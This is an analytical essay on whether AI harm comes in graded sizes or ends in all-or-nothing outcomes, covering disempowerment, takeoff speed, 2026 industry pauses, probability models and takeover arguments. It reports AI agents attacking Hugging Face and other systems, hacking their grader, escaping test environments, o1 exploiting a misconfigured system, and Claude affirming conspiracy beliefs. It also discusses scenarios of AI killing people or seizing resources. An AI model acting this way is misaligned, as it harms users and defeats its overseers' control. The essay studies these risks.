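Losses would follow a power law if they grew without limit as the factor's distance past the threshold, d, shrank to zero. For example, if the loss were 1/√d, a loss above y would require d to be below 1/y². If the factor were equally likely to land anywhere just past the threshold, the chance of such a loss would be proportional to y^(−2). But an extreme loss would require the factor to land in a very narrow band, so it would be much less likely than crossing the threshold, contrary to the theorem. It is also hard to see why an AI system that barely crossed a danger threshold would do more damage than one that went far past it.

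### Resistance

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe feedback that makes matters worse but none that would slow the decline. He thinks people would notice what was happening and fight back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers demanded limits on AI during their 2023 strike. Many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising.

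He also doubts that the decline would be the same everywhere. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's government has tighter control over companies and public debate. Within a country, people whose income depends on AI might come into conflict with people who have lost their jobs to it. The expectation of extremely powerful AI could also cause a "social singularity", his term for an upheaval large enough to redirect the development of such AI before it arrives.

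Both accounts include resistance to the decline as well as harmful feedback, so the disagreement is about how strong that resistance would be. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues discuss mandatory human oversight, taxes on AI revenue and limits on what AI systems may own. They expect such measures to delay the decline at best, because companies would have strong reasons to evade them and countries that adopted them might fall behind.

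Past resistance may also be a poor guide. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and AI could remove that need. Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect. The lake equation also includes resistance, through the term bx, which pulls dependence down more strongly as dependence grows. This prevents a jump only if b is high enough.

Protests could therefore prevent a jump if they reduced the pressure to delegate beforehand, but the same protests might achieve nothing afterwards. Jedlička concedes that a gradual decline could continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it, that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order, and that people could still lose control permanently. His criticism is a good reason to doubt a smooth, worldwide decline, but a weaker reason to doubt permanent losses of control in some countries. Resistance could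 also turn violent and add to the graded harm from conflict.

Countries that kept human control would preserve skills and institutions that others might later copy. But Kulveit and colleagues worry that the strongest economies would be those where people had the least influence. If so, the countries that kept human control might not stay independent for long.

### Measuring disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of income that goes to AI, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, the share of popular culture that people create, and the complexity of laws. They don't estimate these figures. They also present a simplified model in which wages rise for a while as AI takes over tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. More familiar statistics, such as wages, could therefore look reassuring until quite late.

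The largest direct measurement so far concerns individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. It used AI models to identify conversations that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgments, or lead them to act against their own values. The lead authors work for Anthropic, and two other authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

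The most common serious problem was severe potential to distort a user's view of reality, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,100 in the sample. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases a day. In some of the sampled cases, Claude confirmed a user's belief that a conspiracy was targeting them. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems, compared with under 1% of those about software.

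Signs of actual harm were rarer. The team found evidence of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. For instance, some users sent messages that Claude had written and later regretted sending them. These figures are probably too low, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never go back to say so. The classification was also fairly coarse. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels.

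Sharma and colleagues also studied conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the year, especially after May 2025. New models, a change in who gave feedback or growing trust in AI could each explain the rise, and the data can't separate them. Users rated the conversations with this potential more positively than average. A company that trained its models to please users could therefore make the problem worse without intending to.

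These results are weak evidence about humanity's collective influence. Someone can get accurate, useful advice from a chatbot every day while their employer and government stop needing them. Sharma and colleagues also don't count the loss of a skill as disempowerment unless people need it to understand the world or to act on their values. They give the example of people who rely on satellite navigation and can no longer find their way by the stars. But a society that wanted to take decisions back from AI would need people who still had the relevant skills. To measure whether a society could do this, researchers would need different evidence, such as how well a hospital or ministry copes when its staff switch off the AI for a week.

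## How the speed of AI progress affects intermediate harm

The speed of AI progress affects how much time a society has to preserve its skills and repair its institutions. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far above human level. A slow takeoff is harmless in itself, but it lengthens the period in which AI can cause catastrophes but cannot yet take control of the world. More disasters could happen during that period, though society would also have longer to build defences against them.

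### A longer window

Suppose that AI disasters above some chosen size happen at random, at an average rate of 0.5 a year. The chance of at least one in T years is

1 − e^(−0.5T)

The chance is 22% if the dangerous period lasts six months and 92% if it lasts five years. The table adds larger disasters, using the tail index of 0.74 that Henderson and colleagues found for cyber events.

| Size of disaster | Chance in six months | Chance in five years |
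|---|---|---|
| At least the chosen size | 22% | 92% |
| At least 10 times larger | 4% | 37% |
| At least 100 times larger | 0.8% | 8% |

This example assumes that the yearly rate of disasters is the same however fast AI improves. That is reasonable for wars and attacks, because hostile states and criminals are active every year whether or not AI has improved. But accidents may come mainly from new models. If a fast takeoff packed five years' worth of new models into six months, the rate would be 5 a year and the chance of at least one disaster would again be 92%. In that case, slow progress would spread the same number of disasters over a longer period, leaving more time to respond between them.

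### The dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky

Researchers have long disagreed about the likely duration of takeoff. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano later proposed an economic test, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, compares this test with historical growth.

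An economy that grows by 3% a year takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so Christiano's "slow" takeoff would still be far faster than any past growth in the world economy. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* warns that people will wrongly take "slow" to mean that powerful AI is a long way off.

Christiano argued in 2018 that before anyone built an extremely powerful AI, someone would build a slightly weaker one and profit from it, and that AI would therefore transform the world before it could take over. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone unless researchers first learn to control it, disagreed in a 2021 debate. He pointed out that chimpanzees have brains much like ours but far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. Christiano replied that evolution never selected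 chimpanzees for their usefulness, whereas companies try to make every AI system as useful as they can.

Yudkowsky also compared self-improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average but can keep growing if each produces 1.001. Similarly, a small technical advance might take AI from improving itself a little to improving itself explosively. Until that happened, he expected laws and bureaucracy to keep AI out of much of the economy, so economic growth could look normal.

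If Yudkowsky is right that AI will advance suddenly, there may be little time for intermediate disasters, and harm would cluster at two levels, minor and catastrophic. If Christiano is right that progress will be more gradual, AI that can cause many kinds of disaster will be in use for years before any AI can take over. Their forecasts differed less than their arguments. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

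### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect much slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, because companies must turn each new method into products and people must reorganise their work around them. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, until owners redesigned them around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

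Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI methods could improve suddenly. They think this matters less than it seems, because they expect most harm to come from using AI rather than developing it. They think the most important risks are inequality, job losses, surveillance and weaker democracy, which would be serious but probably not existential.

Slow adoption gives less protection against misuse. Attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in a 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute).

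An incident in the summer of 2026 also suggests that AI can do harm before companies release it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recounts that a swarm of OpenAI's agents, running on an internal model, attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to hack the program that was grading them.

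*AI is not normal technology* objects more generally that although AI's effects may well be gradual at first, this doesn't mean AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

### AI that does AI research

The main reason to expect a sudden speed-up is that AI can help build better AI. In 2025 models of this feedback, much depends on r, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when total research effort to date doubles. If AI does all the research on a fixed supply of chips, and its research output rises in proportion to its efficiency, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

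If r is 1.2 and the first doubling takes six months, the tenth takes about two months. If r is 0.8, the tenth takes nearly two and a half years. A modest difference in r therefore determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, and researchers have to estimate r from a period when people did the research. A shortage of computing power for experiments could lower r. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden guessed in 2025 that there was a 60% chance that this feedback would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one.

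### Evidence on the pace of progress

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete by how long they take a human expert. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that began on 20 April, when the longest task any model could complete with 80% reliability took an expert 1.5 hours. The median expert surveyed predicted that this would rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

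The same experts expected the figure to reach eight hours by 2030, while superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, expected it by 2028. METR had found in 2025 that the length of tasks models could complete was doubling about every seven months. At that pace, it would pass eight hours in early 2027.

These results show rapid progress at software tasks and suggest that experts underestimated it. They are weaker evidence about the wider economy because, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, the easiest tasks to test tend to be the least like complex professional work. A steady trend also can't settle the dispute over takeoff, since Yudkowsky's threshold could lie further along the same curve.

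Amodei's essay provides more direct evidence, since he sees his company's research from the inside. He writes that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation. Progress at the leading companies could still slow again if they ran short of chips or ideas.

The share of research that AI does is also hard to interpret. Suppose AI does its share almost instantly, and people must do the rest at their usual speed. Research goes twice as fast when AI's share is 50%, five times as fast at 80%, ten times as fast at 90% and a hundred times as fast at 99%. The share could rise steadily for years with moderate effects before the last few percent caused a sudden jump in research speed. But if the last few percent consisted of experiments that nobody could shorten, the jump might never happen.

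### Warnings and lasting damage

Whether a slow takeoff does more good or harm depends largely on how people respond to each disaster. A disaster may frighten them into building defences that reduce later harm. But it may also use up money and trust, or get people used to the danger, so that the next disaster does more damage.

Suppose each disaster multiplies the harm of the next by f. If n is the average number of disasters in the window, the expected total harm, counting the first disaster as 1, is

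(e^(n(f − 1)) − 1) / (f − 1)

The table uses the earlier rate of 0.5 disasters a year. When f is exactly 1, the total is simply n.

| Length of window | Each disaster halves the next (f = 0.5) | No effect (f = 1) | Each adds half to the next (f = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Five years | 1.4 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Ten years | 1.8 | 5.0 | 22 |

Over six months, the response to a disaster has little effect on total harm, because a second disaster is unlikely. Over ten years, the response changes total harm by a factor of twelve. If the response to each disaster halves the harm from the next, total harm stays below twice that of the first disaster, however long the period lasts.

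History provides examples of both effects. American steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies once competed by neglecting safety, and Narayanan and Kapoor report that such races ended when regulation made companies bear the costs. Early internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and 15-year-olds could take down major shopping sites and search engines. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, the software industry responded with automated testing, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws. After a 2015 outbreak of the respiratory disease MERS, South Korea changed its law to allow rapid approval of medical tests, and it approved its first COVID-19 test about two weeks after its first case.

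COVID-19 had the opposite effect in parts of the United States. By September 2021, at least 26 states had passed laws that permanently weakened public-health powers, according to Kaiser Health News. The space shuttle is a clearer case of people getting used to danger. From 1981, engineers found that hot gas was damaging the seals in its booster rockets. Because the shuttles kept returning safely, managers came to accept the damage. In January 1986 a seal failed, and the seven astronauts aboard Challenger died.

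People can also overreact, or respond to the wrong thing. Narayanan and Kapoor note that a public backlash severely limited nuclear power in many countries, depriving them of some of its benefits.

People seem to learn best from harm when its cause is obvious. After a car crash, investigators can usually establish whether the car was at fault, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that researchers still disagree about how much harm social media does. Graded harm from AI poses the same problem. In Windows on Theory, Barak guesses that if AI turns out badly, the most likely reason is a combination of many factors with no single cause. People might learn little from such a combination or from a gradual loss of control, because both would give poor warnings.

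### Incidents and pauses in 2026

The Hugging Face attack was close to an ideal warning because it was conspicuous and, as Amodei notes, hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

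OpenAI responded to these warnings by announcing a two-week pause in some of its training in August and improving the security of its tests. But its agents escaped from a test environment again in September, and *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the earlier improvements had proved insufficient. OpenAI says its second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October.

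The warning also affected OpenAI's competitors. Amodei cited the attack and the faster pace of progress as his two reasons to slow down. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. Now, he argues, an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that the heads of other large AI companies supported him.

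*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), announced that Anthropic had moved the initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company did this mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the delay.

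The delay will probably do little to slow AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because other research continues. He thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. Even if the true figure were a week, most of the benefit would have to come from Anthropic's work on security and alignment during the six weeks.

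Waiting periods could have a larger effect. Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, not to use each new frontier model for research on more capable models until 14 days after training. Lifland estimates that keeping this promise throughout takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. If a law imposed the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends, the delays would be about 2 months for AI research and 3.5 to 5 months for office work. All these estimates are very uncertain.

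Critics want delays much longer than 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the level he fears. A 14-day wait for each generation would then add only 84 days. The AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, proposed in July to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

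A single company cannot delay AI progress that long. Amodei says leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Lifland concludes that a slowdown of many years would probably require an agreement with China, but he reads Amodei as suggesting that action within the United States could be enough.

Governments have been slower to respond than companies. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan called government efforts to prepare for AI disasters "underwhelming". They had seen no concrete federal action, even on measures that both sides of the debate support, such as transparency and outside audits. One group of representatives had written a letter urging better coordination on cyber risks. Amodei has since proposed laws that would require risk assessments and independent testing. Until such laws exist, the pauses remain voluntary,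 and a company falling behind its rivals can abandon them.

### Slow progress with an all-or-nothing result

Even if takeoff is slow and people learn from each disaster, the final state may still be all or nothing. Barak treats misalignment, the gap between what AI systems do and what people want, as a quantity that changes continuously while AI builds better AI. He expects it to either grow or shrink, because staying exactly constant would be a remarkable coincidence. If it changed by 5% a month, after five years it would either be about 19 times as large or have fallen to about a twentieth of its original level.

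In either case, AI could cause harm of many sizes during those five years. Barak is optimistic that developers can reduce misalignment, and he expects warning signs if AI is on course to take over. Slower progress would give people more time to notice those signs and change direction. But if misalignment kept growing, people could live through years of limited, recoverable disasters and still permanently lose control.

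## Whether graded harm ends in an either-or outcome

A small model with invented numbers shows how years of limited disasters can still lead to an either-or result.

### A model with two permanent outcomes

Suppose that each year the world is in one of four states: it is normal, it is damaged by recent AI disasters, people have lost control, or people's control is secure. The last two are absorbing, meaning that the world never leaves them. The table gives the yearly chance of each move between states.

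| This year | Normal next year | Damaged | Control lost | Secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 85% | 10% | 1% | 4% |
| Damaged | 30% | 65% | 5% | 0% |

A world that starts out normal then develops as follows (rounded to whole percentages).

| Time | Normal | Damaged | Control lost | Secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 10 years | 45% | 15% | 14% | 26% |
| After 50 years | 6% | 2% | 35% | 58% |
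| In the end | 0% | 0% | 38% | 62% |

Normal and damaged worlds each have a 5% chance a year of reaching a permanent state, so the share still undecided after t years is 0.95^t. To get the final chance of loss, call it h for a normal world and k for a damaged one. Each must equal the average of what the next year may bring:

h = 0.85h + 0.10k + 0.01

k = 0.30h + 0.65k + 0.05

The solution is h = 0.38 and k = 0.47. About 59% of the losses occur while the world is damaged, although it spends only 22% of its undecided years in that condition.

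Temporary damage therefore affects the final result a good deal. If the yearly chance of recovery doubles to 60%, the final chance of loss falls from 38% to 31%. If instead the rate of disasters halves from 10% to 5% a year, the final chance of loss falls to 30%. Even with no disasters it would be 20%, because a normal world can also lose control directly.

One of the model's harsher assumptions is that a damaged world can't become secure without first recovering. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, consider the opposite possibility, that an accident frightens humanity into a lasting ban on more powerful AI. They expect that a disaster that killed half of humanity would persuade the survivors to support a ban, but that a very small one wouldn't persuade anyone. If damaged worlds had the same 4% chance a year of becoming secure as normal ones, the final chance of loss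 would again be 31%. But the paper also points out that no past accident has restrained a technology for close to a thousand years.

The either-or result comes from the assumption that only the two extremes are permanent. Suppose a damaged world also has a 5% chance each year of becoming permanently damaged, meaning that it stays poorer or more dangerous but people remain in charge. The final shares are then 30% lost, 17% permanently damaged and 53% secure. If normal worlds also have a 2% chance each year of settling into a permanent division of power between people and AI systems, about a third of all worlds end up between the two extremes.

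Bostrom uses a similar argument in *The Future of Humanity* to dismiss the idea that civilization might collapse and recover forever. If every cycle carries some chance of ending in extinction or in a breakthrough to a much more advanced condition, one eventually will, unless that chance shrinks quickly enough. If the 5% in the model fell by a twentieth of its value every year, 36% of worlds would never reach either extreme. Bostrom thinks a static society, such as one that uses mass surveillance to preserve itself, is more likely to last than a cycle of collapses. The dispute is therefore largely about whether a condition between the two extremes can become more stable as it ages.

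### Why an AI might not stop halfway

Nate Soares, who wrote a 2025 book with Yudkowsky on why superhuman AI would kill everyone, gives the basic argument in *But why would the AI kill us?* He imagines a superintelligent AI that is completely indifferent to people. It could mine both the asteroids and Earth, rather than leaving Earth alone. It would gain from consuming Earth's living things whenever they yielded more energy than it took to collect them. It might also kill everyone unintentionally by enclosing the Sun to capture its light, which would freeze the Earth.

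Soares adds that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival to the first. He expects that killing people would be easier for an AI than policing them indefinitely. If so, partial control would be unstable, because each side would have reason to fear what the other might do later.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would not spare Earth just because Earth receives so little of the Sun's light. Earth's share is about 4.5 parts in ten billion, so asking an AI to leave it alone is proportionally like asking Bernard Arnault, with a fortune of $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but that gives him no reason to pay for something he doesn't want.

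Yudkowsky argues that an AI would want so much energy because companies train AI to solve hard problems, and this training rewards persistence. In a security test of OpenAI's o1 model, the program it was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found a misconfigured control system and started a new copy of the program, set to print the secret answer. Yudkowsky also argues that if an AI took a small solar panel into the woods and bothered nobody, its developer would call it a failure and build another. Cappelen and colleagues make the same point about AI systems that leave Earth peacefully.

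The o1 test is good evidence that such training produces systems that look for unintended routes to a goal, and the attack on Hugging Face in 2026 is stronger evidence. Neither shows that these systems would seek unlimited resources. The o1 model was looking for one answer and stopped when it found it. Yudkowsky replies that an AI with a hundred goals would probably have at least one that a little more energy would always advance, and that even a lazy AI might find that the easiest option was to build a helper that wasn't lazy. Both replies are plausible for systems that pursue open-ended goals without supervision, but they depend on how future systems form their goals, which nobody can yet predict well.

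### What it would cost to spare people

Christiano, replying to Soares's essay, accepts that an AI might take over but doubts that people would then live or die because of its indifference to them. He guesses that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources, and that keeping Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month. With effects this small, even a very weak wish to keep people alive, or to be rid of them, would matter more.

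Human behaviour gives some support to this. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on causes most of them care little about, such as protecting wildlife and honouring gods that others worship. Yudkowsky himself calculates that 800 gigawatts, about two parts in a million billion of the Sun's output, would keep every human body running at 100 watts each.

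Yudkowsky accepts that a very small amount of care would be enough, but he thinks it would be no easier to create than complete care. In *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, he compares the task to writing an operating system that behaves like Windows 11 only a tiny fraction of the time, which would still require writing all of Windows 11.

The comparison is persuasive if caring about people requires a detailed understanding of what is good for them. It is less persuasive for a cruder preference, such as not destroying creatures that already exist. According to one reply to Soares, AI systems might pick up something like this preference from training on human culture. Soares also objects that an AI that cared slightly about something like people might redesign them to suit its taste, which he would count as killing us. People who preserved a wilderness might likewise alter it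 to reduce the suffering of its animals.

Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at roughly one half. AI systems at war with each other might grab resources that people need, because a delay of a few days could make one of them lose the war. A weaker AI might kill people to carry out a threat, or because it had no other way to keep them from interfering. The death toll could therefore range from very few people to everyone, depending on how hard the AI had to fight, but in every case the AI would have taken complete control.

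### Whether people could trade with AI

Trade is another way for people to keep something without winning. Under the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, both countries want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia takes 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania takes 10 hours to make either batch. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes the buns for both and buys half its hot dogs from Sylvania, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

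But the law compares trading only with leaving each other alone, and leaves out the option of taking the other side's land. Yudkowsky points to horses, which could still work after cars arrived, but often not well enough to pay for their hay. Suppose a piece of land brings an AI $10 a year in goods if people live there and trade with it, and $100 if it uses the land itself. The AI will do better by taking the land unless that costs more than $90 a year. People would then have to rely on their ability to resist, on laws that the AI systems also needed, or on the AI's goodwill.

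Pessimists often say that people don't trade with ants. In *We don't trade with ants*, Grace (2023) rejects the usual explanation, that ants have nothing to offer. Ants could do useful work in places people can't reach, such as cleaning inside pipes, if anyone could explain the job to them and agree on a price. AI systems and people can talk to each other, so that obstacle would not apply. This is a good reason to expect trade while people still have skills, property or legal powers that AI needs. But that trade may not last, because an advanced AI might eventually build something that does the same work for less than it costs to keep a person alive.

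The essay *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction of the distribution* is more hopeful about trade. It calls for taking AI welfare much more seriously, partly because good treatment would show future AI systems that humanity is willing to cooperate. The value of that signal depends on whether the AI can expect people to keep their promises and whether it still needs anything from them.

### Whether shared power would last

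The same essay describes intelligence as "jagged", meaning that AI could be a superhuman mathematician or scientist but remain ordinary in other respects. People might then keep an advantage in some kinds of work, and different AI systems might depend on each other. The essayist also expects weaker AI to come first and the changes it brings to make society more resilient on balance.

AI's uneven abilities are a good reason to doubt that the first powerful system would suddenly and completely take over. They give less protection once AI has passed people at the skills that matter in a conflict, such as hacking, persuasion and making weapons. A system that couldn't write a good novel might still win a war. Developers can also combine specialised systems, so that one makes up for another's weaknesses.

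Having many AI systems would not necessarily help either. Several replies to Soares object that he assumes a single AI in charge of the world. One answer is that European colonial powers constantly fought each other and still conquered other peoples. AI systems could bargain over how to divide the world and leave humanity out. People would get a share of power only if at least some of those systems were reliably on their side.

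Shared power between people and AI systems is possible but not stable by default, partly because unequal growth could undermine an arrangement that began as equal. Suppose each side starts with half of the world's wealth, and the human half grows by 5% a year while the AI half grows by 20%. After 50 years, the human share is about 0.1%. Owning part of the faster-growing economy would prevent this only if AI systems and governments continued to respect that ownership.

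### Permanence works in both directions

Empires and dictatorships have always faced rivals, rebellions and the deaths of their rulers, so there is little historical reason to think that any form of rule is permanent. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes a world order that could escape this pattern, in which a single decision-making agency at the highest level can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside. This agency, the singleton, could be an AI, a dictator or a democratic world government.

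*Beyond Existential Risk* explains how AI could make such an order last. An AI told to enforce a constitution could copy itself exactly, store the copies in many places and compare them to check that its goals had not changed, which human officials can't do. Temporary power could also become permanent. Someone who seized power for ten years could use those years to develop ways of holding on for another twenty, and get advanced AI within that time. In the essay's view, permanent "lock-in" of this sort is at least as likely this century as extinction.

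According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thinks that a patient, careful singleton would need surprisingly little ability to spread eventually through much of the reachable universe, and that human intelligence would be enough. This suggests a sharp division between civilizations that fail early and those that go on to control almost everything. But the argument assumes that the civilization has no opponents, so it can't rule out a future divided among several powers.

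Lock-in can preserve such a division just as it can preserve one side's victory. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack, because they are so far apart and defenders could threaten to destroy whatever an attacker wanted. If so, whoever first settled each system might keep it indefinitely. For example, two AI powers and a human one could each hold a third of the stars forever.

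Lasting harm on Earth could also fall short of total loss. An engineered virus might kill some people every year for as long as humanity existed. Some countries, but not others, might pass a tipping point like the one in the lake model and never regain control of their institutions. These harms are permanent only if nobody ever finds a cure or frees those countries, and a civilization with thousands of years to work on such problems would probably solve many of them. The technology that makes an outcome easier to lock in could also make it easier to reverse.

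### Partly good futures

Even complete human control of AI would not guarantee a very good future. *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction of the distribution* suggests that alignment may turn out to be fairly easy, but that humanity is unlikely to use AI for very ambitious ethical projects, such as giving it the goals that people would share if they were wiser and better informed. People might instead use obedient AI to satisfy their ordinary wishes, which could lead to a comfortable future that falls far short of what was possible.

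*Beyond Existential Risk* considers three reasons why the distribution of the future's possible value might still have two peaks. One, suggested by Bostrom, is that any sufficiently good civilization would keep improving until it approached the best possible course. Another is that people might become so rich that they ran out of selfish uses for their money and spent the rest on doing good.

Neither process is reliable, though. A ruler might learn what was right and not care, or avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. Rich people can have selfish desires that are never satisfied, such as the wish to live as long as possible, and those who spend everything on their ideals may have bad ideals, such as filling the galaxy with temples to a god that doesn't exist.

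Value might also have an upper limit. If a hundred billion happy, free people living in peace are already close to the best possible world, then a wide range of surviving civilizations would come close to it too. But bad outcomes probably have no matching lower limit, since ten times as much torture seems about ten times worse. Futures containing some cruelty could then be spread over a huge range below zero, without clustering around a second peak.

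The remaining reason is that the best use of resources might be over a thousand times better than nearly every other likely use. A future in which nobody put resources to that use would then be nearly worthless. The paper leaves this open, but notes that such a gap would not produce two peaks if different groups controlled different resources. If one group put 30% of all resources to the best use and everyone else achieved a thousandth as much per unit of resources, the future would have about 30% of its possible value.

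The division of resources is the strongest argument in Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, provided that the groups can coexist. *Against Maxipok* also argues from uncertainty about which theory is right. It compares this to averaging a two-peaked distribution with a bell-shaped one, where the average has some probability in the middle. Suppose one theory gives a 5% chance that the future will have between 10% and 90% of its possible value, and another gives 80%. Someone with 60% credence in the first theory and 40% in the second would put the chance at 35%.

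That is a large share in the middle, but the other 65% is still concentrated at the two ends. Uncertainty can fill in the gap between two peaks without removing them. The average would also look different if the best futures were far better under one theory than under the other, and philosophers disagree about how to make that comparison.

### Different measures of a good outcome

Some of the disagreement arises because the two sides are measuring different things. Soares writes that he isn't confident people would have no future at all, since they might survive on a spare asteroid or in a zoo that aliens had paid for. He has thought little about these possibilities because he cares most about whether the resources of the whole reachable universe go to something wonderful. Another commenter objects that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed.

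Those two concerns produce very different curves. *Beyond Existential Risk* estimates that about 10^22 star systems are reachable. If an AI took all of them except the Sun, humanity would keep about one part in 10^22 of the resources. That looks the same as extinction on any graph of resources, even though 8 billion more people would be alive, which a graph of lives saved would show.

| Final state | People alive | Human control | Share of the best possible value |
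|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone | None | None | Near zero, unless the AI creates something good |
| AI takes the stars and protects people on Earth | Billions | Little or none | Near zero if measured by resources |
| People and AI systems divide the stars | Billions or more | Partial | Could be anything, depending on what each side does |
| A dictator rules permanently | Billions or more | One person has nearly all of it | Could be anything, depending on the dictator |
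| People share control and use it well | Billions or more | Full | High |

How an outcome is classified can depend on the definitions used. Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as failures to survive. By that definition, humanity would survive if AI systems took over the government but left people largely free in their private lives. Their examples of survival include a kind of wildlife refuge for humans and an escape to planets that AI doesn't want. Sienicki and Sienicki might still class the same arrangement as permanent disempowerment.

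Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Christiano about both survivors and resources, so the choice of measure doesn't fully explain their disagreement. But the case that outcomes cluster around two peaks is stronger for control of the universe than for human lives, because an AI would give up very little by sparing people but could give up a great deal by sharing the universe's resources with them.

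### From collapse to extinction

Whether humanity could recover also depends on the number of survivors. Bostrom argues in *The Future of Humanity* that humanity would probably recover from a global collapse. Even a disease that killed everyone it infected could wipe out 95% of the world's population and still leave survivors, if some groups isolated themselves in time. All past collapses were local, and other societies carried on. He finds it hard to think of a plausible disaster that would leave survivors but prevent them from ever rebuilding.

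Later researchers mostly agree. Writing in 2020, Luisa Rodriguez thought the collapse of civilization was unlikely to lead directly to extinction, even in very severe cases. If a disaster killed 99.99% of today's population, about 800,000 people would remain. A 2007 review by Lochran Traill and colleagues found that estimates of the smallest population a species needs to persist were typically about 4,000. But the survivors would be scattered, and many groups might be too small or too poorly supplied to last.

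Rebuilding industry is less certain than survival. William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that survivors would probably recover, because they would have domesticated crops, libraries and the remains of modern machines to learn from. One of his main worries is that earlier generations have burned much of the easily reached coal. No society has had to industrialise twice, so this evidence is indirect.

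Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg describe three layers of protection in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020). Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone. The risk of extinction is the product of three chances:

P(extinction) = P(it starts) × P(it becomes global, if it starts) × P(everyone dies, if it becomes global)

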